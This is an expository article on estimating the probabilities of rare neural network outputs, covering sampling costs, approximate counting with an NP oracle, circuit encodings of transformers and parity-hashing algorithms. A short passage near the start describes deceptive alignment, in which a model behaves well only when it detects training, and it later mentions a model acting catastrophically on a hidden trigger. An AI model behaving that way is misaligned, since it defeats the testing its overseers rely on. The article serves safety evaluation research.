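# Approximate counting with an NP oracle and the estimation of rare neural network outputs

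## Why very small probabilities are hard to estimate

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a machine learning model produces a certain kind of output when that output is so rare that random sampling would almost never find it. Engineers and financial analysts have long worked on similar problems, estimating the chance of rare failures under the name of rare-event simulation. For neural networks, the problem is also connected to theoretical computer science, because finding the chance of a rare output amounts to counting the inputs that lead to it. In the 1980s, theorists established how hard it is to approximately count the solutions to a problem when each solution is easy to check.

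### The quantity and its uses

The present form of the problem comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, written at the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human intentions. Their definition starts from a model M, which maps each input to an output, and an input distribution D, a precisely specified rule for drawing inputs at random. It adds a property C, a program that reads an output and returns 1 if the output is of the kind in question and 0 otherwise. The number to estimate is

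p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

A triggering input is one on which C returns 1. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, M was a small language model and C checked whether the next token (a word or a fragment of one) was a particular rare token. They also give a less trivial example, "M writes buggy code", which C can check by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and returning 1 if the reply ends in yes. Some later work, such as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), keeps the prompt fixed and looks at the randomness in the model's choice of words. This also fits the definition if the random bits behind those choices count as part of the input.

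The estimate can be no better than C. For an engineering assistant that must never propose a doomsday device, C would have to detect catastrophic proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a detector that is reliable enough.

One reason to estimate p for an output that never appeared in testing is the volume of requests a deployed model handles. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10^-6 per message would occur about 2,500 times daily. A model can therefore pass a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such cases in *Forecasting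 Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Training does not remove the problem. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) report that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs at high rates, and that later training pushes those outputs into the tail of the distribution.

Small probabilities also matter because of distribution shift, since inputs that are rare in testing may become common in use, for instance because users look for them. The extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a model detects clues that distinguish training from deployment and behaves well only in training. The Alignment Research Center argues that such a model would occasionally misread the clues, so its p during testing, though tiny, would be higher than a harmless model's. This argument works only if D gives some weight to the situations in which the model would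 misbehave. The Center acknowledges that testers will miss the misbehavior if they cannot construct the input that triggers it.

### What sampling costs

The obvious method is to draw n inputs from D, run the model on each, and report the fraction on which C returns 1. This fraction equals p on average, but it varies from sample to sample. Each draw gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), and the average of n draws has standard deviation √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, √((1−p)/(pn)). For small p this is very nearly 1/√(pn), where pn is the expected number of triggering inputs in the sample. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 triggering inputs, which takes about 100/p draws. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the general formula of 1/(pδ²) draws for a relative standard error of δ.

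Estimating one probability of 10^-9 by random sampling, with a relative standard error of 10%, takes about 10^11 draws. That equals forty days of ChatGPT traffic at the rate Liu and colleagues cite, and a standard error of 1% would take a hundred times as many draws. Wu and Hilton obtained reference values for their experiments by running each model on 2^32 random inputs, roughly 4.3 billion. A token with probability 10^-9 appears about four times in a sample of that size, which gives a relative standard error near 50%, so even the reference values are rough for the rarest tokens.

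When the number of draws n is far below 1/p, the sample mean is usually exactly 0. The chance of seeing no triggering input in n draws is (1−p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which is 99.9% for a million draws and p = 10^-9. The estimate would almost always be 0 for p = 10^-10 or 10^-20 too, and Wu and Hilton point out that the sample mean cannot be used to distinguish such values. An accurate estimate does require on the order of 1/p draws, because the sample mean can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. With far fewer draws, none of these values is close to p, since 0 is too low and 1/n is already far too high. The appendix to *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) gives the formal version, which is that the probability of missing any fixed relative accuracy goes to one as pn goes to zero.

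If p were above 3/n, then n draws would produce at least one triggering input with probability of about 95% or more. A million draws without one therefore support the claim that p is below 3 × 10^-6. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a p just under that bound would still produce almost 7,500 incidents daily.

### Additive and relative error

The 3/n bound is an additive guarantee, which is of little use when p is much smaller than the allowed error. An estimate q has additive error at most ε if it lies within ε of p, and relative error at most ε if it lies within εp of p. Suppose p = 10^-9 and the method guarantees an additive error of at most 10^-6. Then 0 is an acceptable estimate, and so is 10^-6, which is a thousand times too large. A program that ignores the model and always prints 0 would meet this guarantee for every p up to 10^-6. At the traffic above, the true rate is 2.5 incidents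 per day, but acceptable estimates range from 0 to about 2,500. A relative error of at most 10% would narrow that range to between 2.25 and 2.75.

The same consideration applies to scoring estimators. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 for a true value p and an estimate q, which depends only on the ratio of the two. If p = 10^-100 and the estimate is 10^-10, the squared error is only about 10^-20, while the Itakura–Saito loss is about 206. The loss becomes infinite when the estimate is 0, and sampling-based methods often return 0. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore proposed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is 0 and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The ranking of the methods they compared changed with the choice of loss.

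How small the relative error needs to be depends on the use. A firm deciding whether to expect two incidents a year or two thousand can accept an estimate that is off by a factor of two, and the Alignment Research Center expects that rough estimates would be enough to separate a deceptive model from a harmless one. But every use requires the error to be in proportion to p.

### Some vocabulary from complexity theory

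If m random bits generate each input, then p can be as small as 2^-m without being zero, and estimating a probability that small by sampling takes on the order of 2^m draws. Complexity theory studies which problems require this kind of exponential computation. Its basic standard for a feasible computation is polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

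A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes some bits as input and produces one bit. A small example, which the Alignment Research Center uses as a formula, is

(x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5).

The circuit has twelve two-input AND and OR gates. A computer can easily compute its output for given values of the five variables by working through the gates in order.

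SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables makes a given formula true. The formula here is true when x1 is true and the other four variables are false, so the answer is yes. With five variables, one could try all 32 settings, but with 300 variables there are 2^300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a setting of the variables that satisfies the formula is such a proof. Another question in NP is whether a road map allows a round trip that visits each town exactly once, where the proof is the route. A polynomial-time procedure can translate any question in NP into a SAT question. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Most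 researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

The counterpart of NP is coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "no" has a short, checkable proof. The question "Is this formula false under every setting of its variables?" is in coNP, because one satisfying setting proves that the answer is no. No known kind of proof for a "yes" stays short for every formula. The same asymmetry applies to neural networks. A red team, a group that deliberately looks for failures, can prove that a model has a triggering input by exhibiting one. The claim that a model has no such input is a coNP claim, and failing to find one does not prove it.

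An oracle is an imagined device that correctly answers questions of some fixed type, each in a single step. An NP oracle answers SAT questions. Six questions are enough to find a satisfying setting of the formula above. We first ask whether one exists, then fix the variables one at a time, asking after each choice whether a solution remains. The oracle is also right when the answer is no, so it can answer coNP questions too.

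Randomized polynomial time, or BPP, is the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer using random bits, with at least a 2/3 chance of being right on every input. Running the algorithm repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as desired. The standard example is checking whether two complicated algebraic expressions are equal by substituting random numbers and comparing the results.

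#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that go with NP. It asks how many solutions there are, where each is easy to check. For the formula above the count is 20. Each of its three clauses is false under exactly four settings, no setting makes two clauses false at once, and 32 − 12 = 20. A random setting therefore satisfies the formula with probability 20/32, or 5/8. In Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, the opening example of the subject is likewise a probability. If every node of a network fails with probability 1/2, the chance that a path survives between two given points is the number of surviving networks that contain one, divided by 2^n for n nodes.

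Counting solutions can be far harder than deciding whether one exists. A computer can tell in linear time whether a directed graph contains a cycle, but a polynomial-time algorithm for counting the cycles would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

BPP^NP is the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve with access to an NP oracle. Approximate counting is the most useful example here.

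### Between search and exact counting

Let f be a Boolean function of m bits that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, and let p be the fraction of inputs on which f equals 1. By a theorem that goes back to Larry Stockmeyer in 1983, here in the formulation of *On the Complexity of Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2025), a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can output a number α such that

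(1 − η)p ≤ α ≤ (1 + η)p

with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time is polynomial in m, 1/η and log(1/δ). The quantity 1/p, which ruined the sampling method, does not appear. A probability of 2^-300 costs no more, up to a polynomial, than a probability of 1/2. Stockmeyer's own version needed a stronger oracle, one for questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y …". As Traxler (2012), in *The Relative Exponential Time Complexity of Approximate Counting Satisfying Assignments*, recounts, a later result on random hash functions brought the requirement down to NP.

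Estimating p to within a relative error η is NP-hard for any η below 1. Such an estimate must be 0 if p is 0 and positive if p is positive, so it determines whether a solution exists, which is the SAT question. Exact counting appears to be much harder. By Toda's theorem, an oracle for exact counts would answer every question in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that begins with NP and coNP and adds further alternations of "there is" and "for every". Trevisan (2010), in *Counting Problems*, concludes that approximate and exact counting cannot be equally hard unless this hierarchy collapses, which few researchers expect.

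Estimating a tiny probability within 10% is hard, but in the worst case it is not much harder than deciding whether a triggering input exists. The Alignment Research Center takes the NP-hardness as a sign that accurate estimates are probably out of reach in general, and aims for something weaker. A more hopeful reading is that NP-hardness does not rule out success in practice, since SAT solvers handle many large industrial formulas and red teams do find triggering inputs. If an estimate takes only polynomially many searches, a good search method can also be used to estimate the probability.

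The approximate counting theorem assumes an NP oracle that always answers correctly, including when the answer is "no". In practice, a SAT solver or a red team takes the oracle's place, but a solver may run out of time and a red team may fail to find an example that exists. How useful it is that the problem is "only NP-hard" depends on how much of the theorem's guarantee still holds with these substitutes.

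## Turning a model's rare output into a counting problem

The approximate counting theorem applies to a Boolean function f of m bits. To use it on a neural network, we write "the model gives the rare output" as such a function, where the m bits represent all the randomness in the model's use. This works only for input distributions, models and properties that meet certain conditions.

### From coin flips to a circuit

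The construction starts from a coin string r, the result of m fair coin flips. A sampler S, which is a program that turns random bits into a draw from D, reads r and produces an input. The network M turns this input into an output, and the property check C reads the output and returns 1 or 0. Running the three programs in sequence gives a single function, f(r) = C(M(S(r))). All 2^m coin strings are equally likely, so if f equals 1 on N of them, then

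p = N/2^m.

Suppose inputs consist of two tokens, and each token is A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 and C with probability 1/4. Two coin flips can generate each token if 00 and 01 give A, 10 gives B and 11 gives C. If the rare output occurs only on the input "AC", the triggering coin strings are 0011 and 0111, and p = 2/16. The input "AC" has two coin strings because it is twice as likely as "BC", which has one. Counting coin strings instead of inputs therefore accounts for unequal probabilities. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, built a tool that counts the inputs on which a network has a given property. They weight all inputs equally and leave other distributions to future work.

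The function f is also a Boolean circuit of moderate size. Any program that runs for a fixed number of steps translates into a circuit with a bounded number of gates per step. The translation is almost direct for neural networks, because a forward pass (one run of the network on one input) performs the same additions and multiplications in the same order for every input. Each operation becomes its own block of gates. According to *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), transformers, the architecture behind current language models, fit into circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows. This result assumes that gates can take majority votes and that the length of the numbers grows only logarithmically with the input.

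Running the circuit once checks whether a coin string is triggering. Deciding whether any triggering strings exist is therefore in NP, and computing their number, N, is a #P problem.

SAT solvers usually read formulas in conjunctive normal form, an AND of clauses that are each an OR of variables or their negations. Tseitin's standard translation from circuits adds one variable per gate. An AND gate g with inputs a and b becomes the three clauses (not g or a), (not g or b) and (g or not a or not b). The coins determine the value of every gate, so each triggering coin string extends to exactly one satisfying assignment, and the count stays the same. Some shorter encodings lose this property. Baluta and colleagues describe a small sorting circuit that encodes the condition x1 + x3 ≥ 2. Only one pair of values satisfies the condition, but the encoding has two satisfying assignments because it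 leaves an extra variable free. They fix this by counting only distinct settings of the original variables.

### What the construction requires

The sampler must finish within a number of coin flips fixed in advance. This makes a fair choice among three tokens impossible, because b flips have 2^b equally likely results and 2^b is never divisible by three. A sampler could flip two coins, assign a token to each of three of the four results and start again on the fourth, but then the number of flips has no upper limit. If it stops after 50 rounds, the probability that it has not chosen a token is about 10^-30.

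Text length raises the same difficulty. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings. There are infinitely many such strings, so no finite m covers them all. Capping replies at L tokens makes m finite, and deployed systems already have such a cap. If a system has no cap, adding one for the analysis changes p by at most the probability that a reply exceeds L tokens.

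Without a cap on text length, the problem may have no algorithm. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved that, for an idealised class of transformers that classify texts, no algorithm can always decide whether a transformer accepts at least one text. If texts have at most n tokens, the question is NP-complete (in NP and NP-hard), provided that the size of the problem includes all n token positions, as the size of a circuit does. If n is just a number in the problem's description, a few digits can specify an enormous length, and the question becomes complete for NEXPTIME, where even checking a proof may take exponential time.

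The sampler can otherwise be as complicated as one likes. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently in their experiments, but they suggest using a separate generative model to produce the inputs, and that model's gates would become part of the circuit. A red team's automated procedure for writing prompts could also be the sampler. No program can sample the prompts that users will send next year, so testers have to substitute their own program, and p then applies only to that program's prompts.

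The circuit also has to reproduce the model's arithmetic to the last bit. Computers store numbers in formats of fixed width and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 equals 0 because representable numbers near 10^8 are 8 apart, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 equals 1. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, so a coin string may trigger the rare output on one run and not on the next, and N is well defined only for a fixed order. The order matters for inputs on which two outputs nearly tie, and these may be a large share of the triggering inputs when the event is rare. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, warn that verification tools that assume exact arithmetic can go badly wrong on real hardware.

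The literature is less clear on whether fixed-width arithmetic makes the existence question harder. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verification is PSPACE-hard, and so probably beyond NP, when a formula about individual bits specifies the forbidden outputs. Alsmann and colleagues dispute the common view that fixed-width arithmetic causes this hardness. They show that the problem stays NP-complete, even with such formulas, when the precision is fixed. The extra difficulty remains when the width is given separately from the network, because a short decimal number can then specify exponentially wide registers. A circuit that explicitly lists every gate avoids this difficulty.

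Finally, C must be a program with a time limit. It can check that code does not crash within a million steps on 100 given test inputs, but not that the code never crashes, because no program can decide that for all code. If C uses GPT-4 to judge whether code contains bugs, the circuit has to include GPT-4 at every step of its reply, which would take far more gates than the small models that Wu and Hilton tested. The developers would also need GPT-4's weights.

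### Sampled outputs and rounded probabilities

Wu and Hilton ran their models at temperature 0, where the model always picks its highest-scoring token, so all the randomness is in the input. At higher temperatures, the model draws each token from a probability distribution. For each output token, the circuit runs the network, computes the probabilities, uses b fresh coins to choose a token and feeds that token into the next copy of the network. A reply of L tokens adds bL coins to m. Yang and colleagues use the same circuit with a fixed prompt, so all the coins go toward choosing output tokens.

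The same prompt may then trigger the rare output for some output coins but not others. Knowing that a triggering coin string exists also becomes much less informative. The softmax function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability. In exact arithmetic, every string up to the length cap can therefore occur, and p is positive for any property that at least one such string has. A red team that finds one triggering coin string has learned almost nothing about N.

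A sampler that flips b coins can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 2^-b, and the true probabilities rarely are. For example, ten coins have 1,024 outcomes, so three equally likely tokens can get 341, 341 and 342 of them. Two of the tokens are then about 0.1% too rare and the third is about 0.2% too common. In general, the sampler can read the b coins as a number u between 0 and 1 and pick the first token at which the running total of the probabilities exceeds u. Rounding the running totals down to multiples of 2^-b changes each token's probability by less than 2^-b.

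The important quantity is the relative error that rounding causes in p. Let q be the smallest positive probability that any token has, and let r = 2^-b/q. Rounding multiplies each token's probability by a factor between 1 − r and 1 + r. The probability of a text of k tokens is a product of k such probabilities, so it changes by a factor between (1 − r)^k and (1 + r)^k. Since p is a sum of probabilities of texts, the same bounds hold for p, however small p is. With k = 33 tokens, b = 64 coins per token and q = 10^-9, the relative error is below 2 × 10^-9.

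This guarantee fails for tokens less likely than 2^-b. Such a token may get no coin strings, and then every triggering text that contains it is left out of the count. Each extra coin per token halves r, so fixing this takes few extra coins. Positive numbers in 32-bit floating-point format are all multiples of 2^-149, so 149 coins per token would reproduce the stored probabilities exactly if they added up to 1. In practice the sum is off by a rounding error, which the sampler has to assign to some token.

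### Behaviour that depends on the outside world

Wu and Hilton expect the behaviours people actually worry about to involve long generated texts or interaction with the external world. Longer texts only make the circuit larger. Interaction is a more serious obstacle. When an agent opens a web page or waits for a user's reply, the coins r do not determine what comes back, so there is no closed circuit and no N to count.

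We can replace the world with a simulation. A sandbox with fixed files and predictable tools is a program, so we can include it in the circuit, with extra coins for any randomness. The resulting p is the probability of the behaviour in the sandbox, and how well it estimates the real-world probability is an empirical question.

A tester can sometimes define the property by what the agent requests, leaving out the consequences. Yang and colleagues mention an agent issuing a combination of tool calls that deletes important data, which a program can check against a copy of the database. For an agent that only proposes actions, this covers much of what matters. When later requests depend on earlier replies, someone has to supply the replies, and a hostile user will adapt them to the model's behaviour. The tester can write the user's strategy as a program, but p then depends on that strategy. Finding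 what the worst possible user could achieve is no longer a counting problem.

### Why relative-error estimation is NP-hard

The construction above shows that estimating p is no harder than approximate counting. The converse requires networks whose rare output is as hard to find as a solution of an arbitrary formula. The usual starting point is 3-SAT, which restricts SAT to clauses of at most three literals and is still NP-hard.

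Small networks can compute such formulas. Their units apply the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each input x1, x2 and so on is 0 or 1, and the term "not x3" has the value 1 − x3. If s is the sum of a clause's terms, then ReLU(1 − s) is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. A second layer adds up these values over all clauses and computes ReLU(1 − sum), which is 1 if no clause is false and 0 otherwise. For the three-clause formula of the previous section, the first layer is

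a = ReLU(x3 − x1 − x4), b = ReLU(x2 + x5 − x3 − 1), c = ReLU(x4 − x2 − x5),

and the output is ReLU(1 − a − b − c). With five coin flips as input, this network outputs 1 with probability 20/32. A formula with n clauses needs n + 1 units. All the values are integers, which 32-bit floating-point numbers represent exactly up to about 16 million, so the argument does not depend on idealised arithmetic.

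Baluta and colleagues give a similar proof for networks in which all weights and signals are +1 or −1. Their printed construction needs two small corrections. The unit for a clause with m terms has a bias of m, which makes it fire even when every term is false. The bias should be m − 1. Each variable must also feed all its clauses from one shared input. Otherwise the count includes assignments in which the same variable is true in one clause and false in another.

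An algorithm that estimates p for every network within a relative error below 1 thus solves 3-SAT. The same is true of much weaker guarantees, because an estimate that may be off by a factor of a million in either direction must still be 0 exactly when p is 0. A randomized polynomial-time algorithm that gave such estimates with high probability would solve every problem in NP. Baluta and colleagues point out that this applies to sampling methods too, and that an efficient approximation scheme of this kind would imply NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that randomized polynomial-time algorithms solve with errors only when the correct answer is yes. Computing p exactly is #P-hard, since counting a formula's satisfying assignments is #P-complete, a result of Valiant's that *Approximate Model Counting* (2023) recounts. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves the same for counting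 a network's unsafe inputs.

Estimating p is still hard if we exclude the case p = 0. Take a formula F and add 100 coins that F ignores. Let the output be 1 if F's coins satisfy F or if all the coins, including the extra 100, come up 0. If F has no solution, N is 1. If F has a solution, N is at least 2^100, because the extra coins can take any values. So p is never 0, but an estimate within a factor of 2^49 is enough to tell whether F has a solution.

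A fixed lower limit on p changes the conclusion. If only probabilities above 10^-12 matter, about 10^14 random draws give a relative standard error of 10% or better, however large m is. This number of draws is constant, and so formally polynomial, though it would take a great deal of compute for a large model. NP-hardness applies to probabilities that may shrink exponentially as the number of coins grows. The Alignment Research Center's corresponding worry about AI is a model that acts catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies a particular 3-SAT formula.

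### The size of the circuit for a small transformer

The largest model in Wu and Hilton's experiments has four layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The experiments use inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. A forward pass at this scale takes a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware. The table gives the number of multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition) for an input of 33 tokens, assuming, as is common, that the feedforward part of each layer is four times as wide as the model.

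| Part of the network | Calculation | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attention projections | 4 × 512² × 33 tokens × 4 layers | 138 million |
| Feedforward parts | 2 × 512 × 2,048 × 33 tokens × 4 layers | 277 million |
| Attention scores and weighted sums | 2 × 33² × 512 × 4 layers | 4 million |
| Scores for the next token | 512 × 48,262 | 25 million |
| Total | | 444 million |

The gate counts below are rough and treat XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, as a single gate. Multiplying two 8-bit integers by the schoolbook method takes 64 AND gates and about 56 one-bit adders of five gates each. Adding the product to a 32-bit running total takes another 32 adders. That makes about 500 gates per multiply-add and 2.2 × 10^11 gates for the forward pass.

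In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the digits of each number take up 24 bits, and multiplying them takes about 3,300 gates. Aligning the two numbers, adding them, and rounding the result takes perhaps 1,700 more. At 5,000 gates per multiply-add, the forward pass needs about 2.2 × 10^12 gates. A different adder design could change either total by a factor of two.

The remaining parts are small by comparison. A sampler with 64 coins per token compares each group of coins with up to 48,262 thresholds, which takes about 10^8 gates in all. Looking up the vectors that represent the tokens adds about 1%, and the nonlinear functions add a few percent in floating point. Because the weights are constants, each multiplication takes roughly half the work. In the last layer, most of the work for the first 32 tokens is unnecessary, because only the final position determines the next token. None of this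 changes the order of magnitude of the total. A smaller model does not help much either. The one-layer model on which Parulekar and Liu tested their estimates still needs about 1.3 × 10^8 multiply-adds on a 34-token input, or more than 6 × 10^10 gates with 8-bit integers.

The 8-bit circuit is ten times smaller, but rounding a trained model's weights to 8 bits changes some of its outputs and may change a probability of 10^-9 by a large factor. A count for the 8-bit version is an estimate for the original only if someone has shown that the two disagree with probability much less than p.

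With 64 coins for each of 33 tokens, m is 2,112, and an event of probability 10^-9 has about 2^2082 triggering coin strings.

 

Tseitin's translation turns the 8-bit circuit into a formula with about 2.2 × 10^11 variables and 7 × 10^11 clauses, roughly 60,000 times as many variables as in the largest formulas that Baluta and colleagues' tool could handle. If the same model wrote a 100-token reply, the circuit would need about 3.8 × 10^9 more multiply-adds, or close to 2 × 10^12 more gates in 8-bit arithmetic. Size is only part of the difficulty, since a solver can fail on even a small circuit if it computes a cryptographic function.

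## How yes-or-no answers yield an approximate count

An NP oracle can tell whether a circuit f has any triggering coin string. It cannot directly tell whether f has at least 2^30 of them, because the natural proof is a list of 2^30 strings, which takes too long to check. Small counts can be found exactly. If f has N = 12 triggering strings, the oracle answers "yes" when asked whether there are at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 12, then "no" at 13. Trevisan handles formulas with few solutions this way. For larger N, the algorithm randomly keeps a known fraction of the coin strings and asks whether any triggering string is among them. If it keeps about one string in a thousand and the answer is usually "yes", N is probably at least a few hundred.

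### Random parity constraints

The algorithm discards strings with parity constraints. To build one, it flips a coin for each of the m bits to decide whether to include that bit in a subset, then flips one more coin to decide whether the subset's sum must be even or odd. In the two-token example of the previous section, the triggering strings were 0011 and 0111. The constraint "the second and third bits have an even sum" keeps 0111 and removes 0011, while "the third and fourth bits have an even sum" keeps both.

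Before consulting the oracle, the algorithm draws k constraints and attaches them to the circuit. The new circuit outputs 1 only on triggering strings that satisfy all k constraints. Each constraint adds about m/2 XOR gates. Deciding whether the new circuit has a satisfying input is a SAT question, since any such input is a short proof of "yes".

Any fixed string satisfies a constraint with probability exactly 1/2, because the last coin, for even or odd, settles the matter whatever the subset. It satisfies k independent constraints with probability 2^-k. If X is the number of survivors among the N triggering strings, its expected value is

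μ = N/2^k.

The expected number of survivors alone does not make the oracle's answer informative. A filter that fixes k of the bits to random values takes less computation and also leaves N/2^k survivors on average. But suppose that m = 40 and that the 1,024 triggering strings all begin with the same 30 bits and take every possible value in the last ten. This can happen when the rare output depends only on the first few tokens of the input. If the filter fixes the first ten bits, all 1,024 strings survive with probability 1/1,024, and otherwise none does. The average is one survivor, but the oracle answers "no" 99.9% of the time. With only two bits fixed, it would answer "no" three times in four, which would suggest that N is about 2.

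Parity constraints avoid this failure because each one mixes about half of all the bits. A constraint separates two different strings, keeping one and removing the other, exactly when its subset contains an odd number of the positions where they differ. This happens with probability 1/2, because the coin flip that includes or excludes any one of those positions determines whether the number is odd or even. For example, 0011 and 0111 differ only in the second bit, so a constraint separates them if its subset includes that bit, and otherwise keeps both or removes both. One constraint therefore keeps both strings with probability 1/4, as if it kept or removed each independently, and k constraints keep both with probability 4^-k.

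This property is called pairwise independence, and the analysis requires nothing stronger. The independence does not extend to all larger groups of strings. For instance, the string 110 satisfies every constraint that 000, 011 and 101 all satisfy.

### The probability of each answer

For each triggering string, define a variable that is 1 if the string survives, which happens with probability 2^-k, and 0 otherwise. Each variable has variance below 2^-k. Because the variables are pairwise independent, the variance of their sum X is the sum of their variances, which is at most N/2^k = μ. The standard deviation of X is therefore at most √μ. With 100 expected survivors, the actual number is usually between about 80 and 120, regardless of how the triggering strings are distributed among the 2^m possible strings.

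The oracle answers "yes" when X is at least 1. Since X is never negative, the chance that it reaches 1 cannot exceed its expected value:

Pr[yes] ≤ N/2^k.

The oracle answers "no" when X is 0, which means that X lies a full μ below its expected value. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of a deviation that large by the variance divided by μ², which is at most 1/μ:

Pr[no] ≤ 2^k/N.

The answer is "no" with probability at most 1/16 when the expected number of survivors is 16, and "yes" with probability at most 1/16 when the expected number is 1/16. The textbook chapter *Randomness and Counting* proves both bounds, up to small constants, for hash functions in general, which are random functions that map long strings to short ones. The k parities form a hash function with a k-bit value, and the constraints keep only the strings that hash to one particular value.

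The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality improves the second bound. It shows that μ² is at most E[X²] times the probability that X is at least 1. Since the variance is at most μ, E[X²] is at most μ + μ². Dividing gives Pr[yes] ≥ μ/(1 + μ), and so Pr[no] ≤ 1/(1 + μ). The improvement matters only when μ is small, which is the range where the algorithm has to decide.

### An estimate within a factor of four

The algorithm first asks the oracle about the circuit without constraints. If the answer is "no", it outputs 0, the exact count. Otherwise, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it asks s questions, each with k freshly drawn constraints, and takes the majority answer. If K is the first k at which the majority is "no", the algorithm outputs 2^K/2.

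At any k with μ of at least 2, each "no" has probability at most 1/3, so the majority of many answers is almost certainly "yes". A majority of "no" at K therefore means that N/2^K is below 2. At any k with μ of at most 1/3, each "yes" has probability at most 1/3. The majority at K − 1 was still "yes", so N/2^(K−1) is above 1/3. Together,

2^K/6 < N < 2 × 2^K,

and N lies between one third of the output and four times the output. For the few values of k with μ between 1/3 and 2, the majority may go either way without harming the guarantee.

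The remaining risk is that the majority answer is wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/3, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that most of s answers are wrong by e^(−s/18), which is below 0.1% for s = 125.

Suppose m = 40 and N = 1,024, so that p = 2^-30, or about 9.3 × 10^-10. The table shows how the probability of a "yes" falls as constraints are added. The third column holds for any set of 1,024 triggering strings. The last column gives the value if each string survived independently of the others.

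| k | Expected survivors | Guaranteed range for Pr[yes] | Pr[yes] under full independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 80% to 100% | 98% |
| 9 | 2 | 67% to 100% | 86% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% to 100% | 63% |
| 11 | 1/2 | 33% to 50% | 39% |
| 12 | 1/4 | 20% to 25% | 22% |
| 13 | 1/8 | 11% to 13% | 12% |

The majority is almost certainly "yes" up to k = 9 and "no" at k = 12, so K is 10, 11 or 12. The corresponding estimates of N are 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which give estimates of p from 4.7 × 10^-10 to 1.9 × 10^-9.

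Repeating the question at each k is convenient but not necessary. *Randomness and Counting* gives a procedure that asks one question at each k and stops at the first "no". The chance of a premature "no" halves with each step further below log2 N, so these chances add up like a geometric series, and the total chance of stopping far too early is below 1/8. The chance of continuing far too long is below 1/6, so the result is within a factor of 16 of the true count with probability above 2/3.

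### Sharpening the estimate with copies

To reduce its error from a factor of 4 to 10%, the algorithm builds a larger circuit from t copies of f. Each copy reads its own m-bit coin string, and the new circuit outputs 1 exactly when all t strings are triggering. Each string can be any of the N triggering strings, so the new circuit has exactly N^t satisfying inputs. If the algorithm estimates N^t within a factor of 4, the t-th root of its estimate is within a factor of 4^(1/t) of N.

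The smallest number of copies t that guarantees a relative error of at most ε is ln 4 / ln(1 + ε), rounded up. For ε = 0.1 this is 15, since 4^(1/15) is about 1.097. An estimate too low by the same factor is still above 0.91 N, so the error stays within 10% in both directions. Copying helps because it magnifies ratios. If the counts of two circuits differ by 10%, the counts for 15 copies of each differ by a factor of 1.1^15, or about 4.2, which a crude estimate can begin to detect.

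Random sampling cannot use this technique. In the example, all fifteen strings trigger at once with probability 2^-450, so the enlarged circuit is much harder to sample than the original. The oracle still answers a question about the enlarged circuit in one step.

A worse starting factor adds relatively few copies, because t depends only on its logarithm. The factor of 16 from the version with one question at each k requires 30 copies, and a factor of 2 requires 8. In *Notes for Lecture 6*, Trevisan (2014) reduces the theorem to a procedure for circuits that separates counts below 2^k from counts of at least 2^(k+1), which yields a starting factor of 2. In earlier notes, he builds that procedure by using k − 5 constraints and asking whether there are 48 different survivors instead of one. The expected number of survivors is below 32 if N is below 2^k and at least 64 if N is at least 2^(k+1),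 so by Chebyshev's inequality a wrong answer is unlikely in either case. However, a question about 48 survivors has to contain the circuit 48 times, so with 8 copies it would contain 384 instances of f, compared with 15 in the method above.

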